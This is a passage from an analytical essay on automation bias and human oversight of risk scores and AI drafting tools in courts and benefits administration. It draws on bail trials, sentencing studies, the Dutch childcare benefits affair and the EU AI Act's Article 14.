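The easiest figure to collect is the "following rate", the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the tool's output. In an invented example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the tool is right in 80 and wrong in 20. Judge A always follows the tool, while Judges B and C sometimes override it. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right one.

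| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a right output | 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Follows a wrong output | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Overrides a right output | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Overrides a wrong output | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Following rate | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 92 | 68 |

Judges B and C both follow the tool 80 times, but B decides 92 cases correctly and C only 68. B follows 95% of the tool's right outputs and 20% of its wrong ones, so she evidently has information that the tool lacks. C follows 80% of each. C would get the same result, on average, if she chose her 20 overrides at random, and she would decide more cases correctly if she copied Judge A.

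To tell B from C, a court needs to know which decisions were right. This is fairly easy to establish when the question is whether a defendant will turn up for trial, but hard when it is whether a brother belongs to a household.

A high following rate also doesn't show that the tool influenced anyone, as in the earlier example of officials who end the benefit in 92 of every 100 flagged files. To find out whether it did, researchers have to compare judges who see the output with judges who decide similar cases without it.

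### A randomised trial of a bail score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison of this kind from Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge there either sets cash bail, which the arrested person must deposit to go free, or accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the recommendation.

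The data cover 1,891 first arrests. The last three rows of the table follow from the published counts.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Match when the tool recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Match when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

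The judge agreed with 70% of the recommendations he or she had not seen. Dyevre mistakenly reports this figure as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had received. When the judge saw the score, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Even with the score, the judge rejected almost half of the recommendations to set cash bail.

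Did the decisions get better? Here researchers face what they call the selective labels problem. They can see whether a released person commits a new crime, but they can't see what a person held on bail would have done if released. Randomisation offers a way round it. Take two invented groups of 1,000 arrested people:

1. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people on a signature, and the police later arrest 100 of them again.
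2. With the score, the judge releases 720, and the police arrest 95 of them again.
3. Chance decided who went into which group, so both groups contain about the same number of people who would be arrested again if released. In the second group, the judge released five fewer of them. Mistaken releases therefore fell by five.
4. Both groups also contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble. The judge released 600 of them in the first group and 625 in the second, so unnecessary bail fell by 25.

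Nobody needs to know how many of the people on bail were dangerous, because that number cancels out. But the method requires that the arrested people don't learn whether the judge saw a score, since knowing this might change how they behave.

In the real data, neither kind of error changed significantly, nor did the total. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, had already reported from an early analysis that the score had little overall effect. They found hints that the score made the judge milder towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the tool alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did, so more deference would probably have made the decisions worse. Their results come from one county and from interim data on around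 40% of the enrolled cases.

A larger trial of the same tool in Utah gives a different picture of the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Utah's judges made this decision online, without a hearing. They had the charges, a police officer's statement of one or two paragraphs, any criminal records they chose to look up and, in a random half of the cases, the score. This is closer than a courtroom hearing to how a benefits official works.

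In Wisconsin the judge was usually milder than the tool, but in Utah the judges were much harsher. In about half of all Utah cases, they required cash bail although the tool recommended release. The published shares imply that the judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about 42% of cases when they could not see the score and 48% when they could. Judges released about 20% of the people whom the tool recommended for release when they could not see the score, and 28% when they could.

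So the score changed agreement by around six points in both places, although agreement started at very different levels. Whether this improved the decisions in Utah depends partly on how bad it is to demand unnecessary bail compared with releasing someone who is arrested again. Imai and colleagues calculated the results under many assumptions about this. If cash bail counts as a serious harm, decisions made with the score tend to be better. Under other assumptions they aren't, or the result is unclear. Whether a judge agrees with a tool too much or too little can therefore depend on the standard used.

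### When overrides are mistakes and when they are not

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cutoff led to a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cutoff with offenders just above it, who were almost the same except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

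The recommendations clearly influenced judges, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because longer sentences for some offset shorter sentences for others. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

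Much of the disagreement concerned age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young offenders less blameworthy. The scores still raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

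These overrides look sensible as sentencing decisions, although someone who cares only about predicting crime could call them unjustified rejection. The judge has to consider blame as well as risk, and the tool measures only risk. Likewise, even a perfectly accurate score could not settle whether Ms Lenart's city should reclaim the money.

In the same study, racial disparities did not measurably change across the state, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores. Judges were also more likely to be lenient with a white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same high score. This difference in leniency resembles selective adherence, although the researchers could not see what the judges believed beforehand.

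Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where the law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

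A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had been jailed, so their behaviour on release couldn't be observed. The researchers estimated it by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges and extrapolating from what happened when a more lenient judge got similar defendants.

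On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70%, like Judge C, did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10%, like Judge B, beat the tool.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but differed in their use of information that the tool did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, whereas the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overvalued facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on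 release.

In this city, most judges would have done better to defer more to the tool, while in Dane County the tool alone did worse than the judge. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tools, judges and methods differ, but they make it hard to defend a general instruction to judges to trust their tools more or less.

### Following a tool for protection

People sometimes follow advice because it will protect them if things go wrong. Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received a recommendation in only some cases. A lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Camner McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that adding the recommendation changed what judges did even though the risk prediction behind it stayed the same. The judges had learnt nothing new about the defendant, but they could now point to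 the recommendation if someone they released committed a crime.

Virginia offers a similar case. The risk score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, and offenders just above a cutoff got sentences 34% longer than those just below it. Yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac cautiously suggest, partly on the basis of interviews, that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they already thought right.

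Public pressure can also push judges towards detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed.

A judge who follows a tool to share the blame gives it weight for a reason unrelated to its reliability. That is deference, even if she thinks the tool is mediocre, and better information about its accuracy won't stop it. Ms Lenart's official has a similar incentive. Somebody will ask him why if he clears a file with a red 86 on it and the claimant turns out to have cheated, but he will probably never have to deal with the case again if he ends an honest cleaner's benefit.

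### Unemployment offices and childcare benefits

Officials in Polish job centres hardly ever overrode their tool, unlike the judges in the bail studies, who did so quite often. From 2014, the officials asked unemployed people standard questions and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned each person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people with the third profile could get very little. Officials could change the profile, but according to Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Suggested explanations were lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the system's legal basis.

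A following rate of over 99% still doesn't show how often the profiles were wrong, but it does limit how many errors the officials can have corrected:

uncorrected errors ≥ wrong outputs − overrides

In 1,000 cases there would have been about six overrides. If the program put 50 of those people in the wrong group, at least 44 stayed there. The human check could have caught most of the errors only if the program was almost perfect, which is hard to believe of a short questionnaire about someone's chances of finding work.

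The override figure may also miss some resistance by officials. They recorded the jobseekers' answers, so an official who expected a harmful profile could have phrased a question differently or entered a more favourable reply. An auditor would then find that the official and the computer agreed. This would help some jobseekers, but only those whose official knew the questionnaire well and happened to sympathise with them.

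In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of parents had to repay childcare benefits after the tax authority wrongly treated them as fraudsters or punished them for small mistakes. Some owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose applications for manual checks, and for years the model gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. Amnesty International reported that the officials who checked these files received no explanation for a high score. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

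Much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair came from officials and judges who deferred to an authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. Under that reading, a parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs lost the whole benefit. Officials applied it, and the country's highest general administrative court accepted it until October 2019. Their deference did not depend on the model, which selected files but did not set the sums. Writers on AI often cite the affair as a case of automation bias, and this partly fits because the reasons for the model's output were hidden. An official who sees only that an application is "high risk" has little to test and may start looking for confirmation.

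Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants made decisions about renewing teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of how a teacher would perform, along with other information that gave reason to doubt it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

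In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result, but participants showed selective adherence, meaning they were more inclined to follow a prediction when it matched stereotypes about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it supposedly came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither greater trust in the algorithm nor selective adherence. The researchers ran this experiment shortly after the benefits affair became a national scandal, and they suggest that civil servants had become more alert to discrimination. If that is right, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

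These experiments compare trust in two sources of advice, so they don't rule out automation bias, though they are often read as evidence against it. If people overtrust experts and algorithms equally, the experiments will show no difference. The participants also had nothing at stake, unlike an official with forty flagged files and a supervisor.

### Signed orders with invented cases

An invented citation is unusually good evidence that nobody checked a document, because looking up a case takes a minute or two and gives a clear answer. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside an order in the divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* that relied on two cases that do not exist. The court suspected that AI had produced them. A lawyer for one side had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it, as often happens in American courts.

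At a conference at Stanford, reported in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026), a San Diego judge said that a California appeal court had reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026, in *Campos v. Munoz*, for signing an order without checking citations that the parties had supplied. She said the ruling put judges on notice that they risk discipline if they sign AI-generated work unchecked.

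The two federal judges who had to correct their rulings in 2025 are a slightly different case, since the invented material came from their own staff. Both later told a senator that the drafts had gone onto the court's public record before the usual review. On that account, the false citations got through because the review was missed, not because the judges read them and believed them.

At the same conference, a law professor put the number of recorded incidents in which lawyers submitted invented citations to federal courts at 1,000 or more. Far fewer court orders are known to have the same problem. Opponents and judges may be catching most false citations before they reach an order, or people may check judges' orders less than lawyers' briefs. Nobody has checked a random sample of orders, so the rate is unknown.

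Invented cases are also the easiest errors to find. A quick search will not reveal that a draft cites a real judgment for a point it did not decide, or that it omits the losing side's strongest argument. If some judges missed invented cases, they probably also miss some of these errors.

Other judges have instead stopped using AI tools after getting inaccurate information. The San Diego judge described several such cases from a survey of 135 colleagues, of whom only 10% to 12% replied. Whether they were right to stop depends on what they had asked the tools to do.

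### From scores to drafts

Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias, especially among lawyers. The results from Dane County and Virginia reasonably support this conclusion. So does a 2019 laboratory study they discuss, in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the tool's advice.

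According to the review, high-quality studies cover a handful of risk tools, almost all in the United States. More research would be needed to see how overriding changes over time, and workload may affect it. The review deliberately leaves out tools that summarise or draft documents.

The review's conclusion is a little too broad, even within its field. Judges who often override the tool may still follow it in the wrong cases, as Judge C shows. The Polish officials, who fall outside the review because they did not work in courts, behaved very differently from American bail judges.

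There are stronger reasons to doubt that the finding applies to language models. A judge can disregard a risk score because it is separate from the evidence and from the reasons she has to give. A draft judgment from a language model comes with the facts already selected, the issues arranged and the reasons written out. To disagree with it, she has to notice what is missing and then write something herself, which takes up the time the draft was meant to save.

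Drafts also contain many more things to check. In a hypothetical draft with 40 separate statements about the facts and the law, each with an independent 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all 40 are correct is about 45% (0.98^40). A judge who tests five statements will find all five correct about 90% of the time, and may conclude that the draft is sound when it is more likely than not to contain an error. Many such errors would be harmless, but some could matter to the case, such as a false claim that nobody has shown that the brother lives elsewhere.

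The override rate is also a poor measure for drafts. A judge who changes 30 words in a ten-page draft has neither followed nor overridden it in the sense used in the bail studies. She may have corrected the one sentence that mattered, or only punctuation. Ms Lenart's official changed a date in his letter, and a log of edits would count that as human intervention.

On the other hand, a draft names sources that a judge can open and makes claims that she can compare with the file, while a bare score of 86 gives her nothing to check. If she dislikes the draft's reasoning, she may notice that she disagrees with the result. Lawyers, who are trained largely to find weak points in texts, may also be better at criticising a written argument than a probability. These would be good reasons to expect less deference to drafts than to scores, if judges had the time to read the drafts critically.

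Experiments could decide between these views, but apart from the Pakistani trial, they have mostly used students or trained reviewers and focused on speed and quality. A 2025 randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave upper-level law students six legal tasks. Some used a legal research tool with document retrieval, some used OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and some worked without AI. Both tools improved the students' work. Students using o1-preview included some invented material in their answers, while those using the retrieval tool included about as much of it as those without AI.

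The students who used o1-preview could have checked its output and sometimes didn't, so the result is some evidence of deference. But o1-preview is two years old, and newer models make fewer errors of this kind, so fewer false statements reach a judge. The judge may also catch a smaller share of them, because someone who has found 200 citations in a row to be correct has little reason to look up the next one.

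A better test would give real judges closed files for which independent experts agree on the answer. Some judges would get only the file, some would also get a correct draft, and others would also get a draft with a planted error, such as omitting a lease that is in the file. If judges with the flawed draft missed the lease much more often than judges with only the file, the draft would have caused the difference. Comparing the judges who had the correct draft with those who had only the file would show how much the tool helps when its output is correct.

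## Arranging the work so that the judge forms an independent view

To help judges and officials form an independent view, a court or authority can change when they see a tool's output, what they see with it and how much time they have. Most experiments on such changes come from medicine or from online studies with laypeople, so judges may react differently. Telling judges and officials to trust their tools less would be a mistake, since most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions when they overrode the tool.

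Crootof writes that the human in a hybrid system needs the right amount of trust in the tool. People who trust it too much accept its conclusion despite contrary evidence or an obviously unfair result. Distrust can be useful, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly dismissed a computer's report of American missiles, but it can also make the tool a waste of money. If judges use a tool's information only some of the time, their decisions may become less predictable than they would be without it.

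Crootof also blames badly designed interfaces for some cases of overtrust. The red 86 on the official's screen in Ms Lenart's case is a small example, because it signals alarm without giving reasons. Crootof adds that people learn how far to trust a tool by seeing it fail, but in court a failure can harm a litigant. Practising on closed files would avoid that harm.

### A provisional view before the output

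One option is to delay the tool's output. The official reads the file and notes what he would decide and why before he sees the score. He can still change his mind afterwards. An auditor can compare his initial and final decisions to see how often the tool changed a decision, which the rate at which officials follow the tool doesn't show.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar measures in an online experiment with 199 people who had to make meals healthier. Participants followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they immediately got advice with an explanation. They disliked the measures that worked best.

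A 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, was less encouraging. Those who recorded a view before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording a view first did not make the task longer. Deciding first may therefore reduce the influence of good advice as well as bad, and people may defend a view because they have written it down. If an official's first view comes from a prejudice about cleaners with irregular jobs, recording it could strengthen selective adherence. Asking him to note what evidence would change his mind might help, though that is a guess.

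If a judge writes down her view before the hearing, the note could look like prejudgment, and a ministry that ran the software could see how her opinions develop, so only she should have access to the note. Summaries are also a problem, because she uses them to avoid reading the file, which she would need to read to form an independent view. She could at least read both parties' written arguments before the summary.

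### Evidence and counter-arguments instead of a recommendation

A tool can also help without recommending anything. It can highlight passages, as in the default-judgment trial, or list the documents relevant to a question. CEPEJ advises that systems be able to give the specific source of each statement, and that developers not prioritize persuasiveness.

Adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation is less promising. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. One of their tasks, answering questions from the American law school admission test, is among the closest to legal work in this research.

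Arguments on both sides may work better than one explanation. In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people assessed disputed claims about Covid-19 after hearing from either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides. Accuracy was about 10% higher with two advisers. In an earlier experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they could not read. They got 88% right after two models debated the answer using checked quotations, compared with 60% without help.

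Both experiments used questions with a known answer. If Ms Lenart's judge had asked for the best argument that the brother lived elsewhere, the tool might have found the lease. But in a case with only one reasonable answer, a language model will still write something plausible for the other side, and the judge will lose time on it. The tool might also supply an argument that neither lawyer made, and the judge would then have to let the parties comment before relying on it.

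### Reasons for agreement as well as departure

CEPEJ's guidelines reject a rule that judges must give reasons when they depart from the tool but not when they follow it. A more demanding rule would require reasons in both cases.

Some support comes from a flight-simulation experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. It matters what people have to account for, since an official who must explain every late file to his supervisor will become faster and probably less careful.

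Taken literally, a duty to explain both agreement with the tool and departure from it would still conflict with CEPEJ's guidelines, because it includes a duty to explain departures. A court could avoid this by asking the judge to explain her findings instead of her response to the tool. For each decisive fact, she would name the document she relied on and the main evidence against her finding. She already has to give the parties reasons, so the new requirement would mostly be to add page references.

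A judge can insert a standard phrase such as "I have considered all the evidence" in seconds, and a language model can write a convincing justification for whatever the judge has just approved, so neither is good evidence that the judge formed an independent view. A page reference is harder to fake because someone can check whether the page supports the finding.

### Stating uncertainty

A predictive model's error rate in files like the one under review is more useful than its overall error rate. An official who knows how often flags based on the population register are wrong has a reason to ask for further evidence, such as a lease.

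The reliability of a language model's answers is harder to judge. In a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, people overestimated how often a model's answers were correct, and longer explanations increased their confidence without making the answers more accurate. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers matched the wording of the answers to the model's internal confidence. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately.

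A single warning does little harm, but people stop reading warnings if the tool attaches one to everything. Warnings also cover only what the output contains. If a summariser omits a lease, there will be no warning about it, but the screen could list the pages that the summary does not refer to.

### Planted errors and unaided cases

For years, airport security software has planted pictures of weapons in X-rays of real bags and then told screeners whether they caught them. People easily miss things that rarely occur. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Someone checking drafts from a mostly accurate program is in a similar position. Wolfe's group later found that short practice runs with many targets and feedback reduced misses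 but increased false alarms.

A court can't responsibly plant an error in a live case, because a party would suffer if nobody noticed it. It could instead plant errors in closed files, change the names, and put the files in the judge's queue. The type of error matters, because a judge who catches every invented citation may still overlook a missing document. Results should go to the judge and, in aggregate, to whoever evaluates the tool. If the results influenced promotions, judges would learn to recognise the tests.

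Having judges decide a random share of cases without the tool provides a comparison group, as in the Dane County bail trial, and keeps them in practice. A 2025 study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues gives some support for the second benefit. At four Polish centres that had started to use AI, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the change to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

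Deciding one case in twenty without the tool might be enough to keep judges in practice, but a single court would learn little from comparing those cases with the rest. A court with 1,000 cases a year would have only 50 unaided ones. If judges made mistakes in 10% of cases with the tool and 15% without it, the court would expect seven or eight mistakes in those 50 cases instead of five, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Several courts would have to pool their results. CEPEJ recommends such comparisons (A/B testing) when courts move from basic administrative tools to drafting support, though mainly to measure efficiency.

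### Pressure to conform or to hurry

None of these arrangements helps a reviewer who has no time. According to Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times in a comment about online platforms that human overseers often have many cases to review and little time. An extreme example comes from American health insurance. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had used software to reject over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

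Crootof points out that courts have an advantage over pilots and soldiers because a judge can pause the proceedings. Judges hurry because of their caseload, and a court that introduces a tool often expects them to decide more cases. If the court raises their quota to match the time it expects the tool to save, judges have no time left to check the tool's output. The court could instead set the quota after measuring how long a proper check takes.

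Pressure to conform can be less visible. Crootof expects judges to favour an algorithm's recommendation, consciously or not, if they face more criticism for rejecting it than for following it. CEPEJ says that even indirect pressure of this kind may undermine judicial independence. The practical answer is to keep individual override rates from anyone who decides on promotions or workloads, although a court may then take longer to identify a judge who uses the tool badly.

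### Training

CEPEJ wants judges to learn where generative tools tend to fail, how to write instructions for them and when to go back to traditional sources. It warns of a "bubble effect", in which a judge is so impressed by a tool that she stops consulting the original case-law databases and documents. It also recommends a "dissenting" attitude towards some of the tool's suggestions, though this attitude could become a bias if judges took it too far.

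Article 4 of the EU AI Act, in its original wording, required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI have adequate knowledge of it. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) argues in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* that this training duty applied whatever a tool's risk category. On that reading, it would have covered Ms Lenart's summariser even if the provider had classed the tool as preparatory.

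A randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan, reported by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in 2025, gives reason to doubt that a training course is enough. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically, before they worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The group that got correct advice scored 84.9% on average, while the group that got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. Because every doctor had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that trained professionals still did considerably worse when the advice was wrong.

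People may check an automated aid more carefully if they have seen it fail than if they have only been warned that it might. In a 2008 laboratory study by Elin Bahner and colleagues, engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might fail, although even they didn't check everything. For courts, this favours a morning of practice on closed case files with faulty summaries over a lecture on automation bias. There is little evidence on training from judges, but a separate trial in the Pakistani courts provides some.

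### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. According to the consolidated text of July 2026, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

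- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely.

With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. A city can end a benefit without confirmation from a second person.

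Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch, because the provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer (here, the city or court that uses the tool) controls. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent overseers but doesn't mention the bias. A provider might therefore put a notice in the manual and do nothing more. In Ms Lenart's case, a notice that people tend to trust scores too much would still leave the official with forty files and no reasons for the score of 86.

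Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about the opposite error, in which people reject correct outputs. A provider could show compliance by designing the tool so that people distrust it, and the resulting errors would harm those affected by the decisions. Enforcement would be difficult too, because automation bias is hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Article 14 of the AI Act as a duty to take measures that actually reduce the bias. Technical standards would refer to current research and make both providers and deployers accountable. They mention prompts, a slower pace and records of decisions, but these measures were suggested mainly for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts. They may not work as well against automation bias, which is largely a problem of attention.

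### Green's objection and the replies

Green would consider even a stricter Article 14 a weak foundation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 policies and argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial tools look acceptable. An authority can answer every criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame for a tool he did not choose and could not assess.

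A 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first point. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Even with the fair system, their own biases affected their choices.

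"Unable" is nevertheless too strong as a general claim. About a tenth of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues improved on their tool, and reviewers of default judgments did better with a well-designed one. Green could answer that an oversight rule also relies on the other nine-tenths. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues offered a more constructive reply, arguing that effective oversight requires an overseer with enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over his own behaviour and the right intentions. Ms Lenart's official had the power to clear her file, but the screen did not give him the reasons for the score, a flaw that could have been fixed.

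Under Laux and Ruschemeier's stricter reading of Article 14, a provider could no longer comply merely by putting a person in the loop, which answers the substance of Green's criticism. Other defenders of human oversight can say that it also gives the claimant someone to talk to and someone who is responsible. That is true, but it is a reason to have a human decision-maker and does not justify using a bad tool.

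Green would keep humans involved, but he proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then review and approve the plan. A small city could hardly run its own experiments, and it might write the justification after deciding to buy. The requirement for evidence still holds despite these objections. If Ms Lenart's city defends its model by saying that officials check every file, it should have to show how many known errors they catch.

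### The official's decision, rearranged

Hiding the score until the official has formed a view would not be enough in Ms Lenart's city. Only files with 80 points or more reach him, so he knows that every file in his queue has been flagged. The city would also have to mix some unflagged files into the queue. The following times are rough estimates for a 40-hour week with 40 flagged files.

| Step for the official | Extra minutes per week |
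|---|---|
| Note a provisional view before the score appears (4 minutes × 40) | 160 |
| Read the reasons for the flag and their error rate (2 × 40) | 80 |
| Request a missing document where the household is in dispute (10 × 10) | 100 |
| Name the evidence for and against the decision (3 × 40) | 120 |
| Decide four unflagged files (15 × 4) | 60 |
| Decide one closed test file and see the result | 20 |
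| Training, one day a year | 10 |
| **Total** | **550** |

This comes to about nine hours a week, or 14 minutes per flagged file. Without more staff, the city would have to reduce his load from 40 flagged files to about 32. If it kept the quota at 40, he would probably fill in the new boxes with standard phrases.

In Ms Lenart's case, requesting a document is the step most likely to matter. She said that her brother had moved out, and the official could have asked for the brother's lease. The reasons for the flag would have given him grounds to ask for it too. He should also decide how much to reclaim before the language model drafts the letter, so that 4,340 euros does not become his starting point.

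### The judge's decision, rearranged

The judge has a 380-page file and a six-page summary. Suppose she now spends 30 minutes on the summary and the pages she looks up, and would need a minute a page to read the whole file. The estimates below again leave out the time she spends writing the judgment.

| Step for the judge | Extra minutes per case |
|---|---|
| Read both sides' arguments and the city's letter, and list the disputed facts | 40 |
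| Open the original documents on each disputed fact, using an index of the whole file | 40 |
| Note a provisional view, with page numbers | 10 |
| Read the strongest case against it, with links to the file | 15 |
| Read the whole file unaided in one case in 20 (average over all cases) | 18 |
| Training and closed test files, two days a year over 200 cases | 5 |
| **Total** | **128** |

An ordinary case would take her about two and a quarter hours with the tool, compared with more than six if she read everything. The tool would still save about four hours, though that is much less than it seems to save now.

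The judge finds the relevant documents mainly through the index, which should come from the court's filing system and account for all 380 pages, so that a gap in the numbering reveals a missing entry. If she has written down "Where did the brother live?" and then sees "Lease, page 212", she has a good reason to open the lease. She should see the summary only after that. If nobody had put the lease in the file, she would have to ask the parties for evidence of where he lived, because summarising the file would not produce it.

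## Whether the tool can supply legal reasons

A judge who has opened the lease and decided where the brother lived still has to explain her decision to Ms Lenart and the city. A language model can write that explanation in seconds, but whether she should sign it depends on the purpose of giving legal reasons.

### The duty to give reasons

Section 39 of the German Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to state the main facts and legal grounds of a written decision and, if it had discretion, the considerations that guided it. French law requires reasons of fact and law for many kinds of unfavourable decision. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but individual statutes often impose one. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to give reasons. Reasons let the person affected see what to challenge on appeal and the court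 see what it has to review.

Authorities may use standard phrases if they relate to the case. The city's sentence about "the composition of your household" hardly does, since it leaves out the brother, the dates and the rule. Danish law also requires the reasons to be truthful, so an authority may not present grounds that merely sound better than the ones it relied on.

Courts have a similar duty under Article 6 of the Convention. In *Hirvisaari v. Finland* (2001), a pension board told a man on a full disability pension that his health had got worse and that he was now entitled to only a partial one. The appeal body simply endorsed this decision. The Strasbourg Court found a violation because the man could not have understood from such reasons why he had lost. But courts need not answer every argument, and the Strasbourg Court accepted in *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999) that an appeal court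 may often adopt the lower court's reasons.

### Justifying a decision and explaining an output

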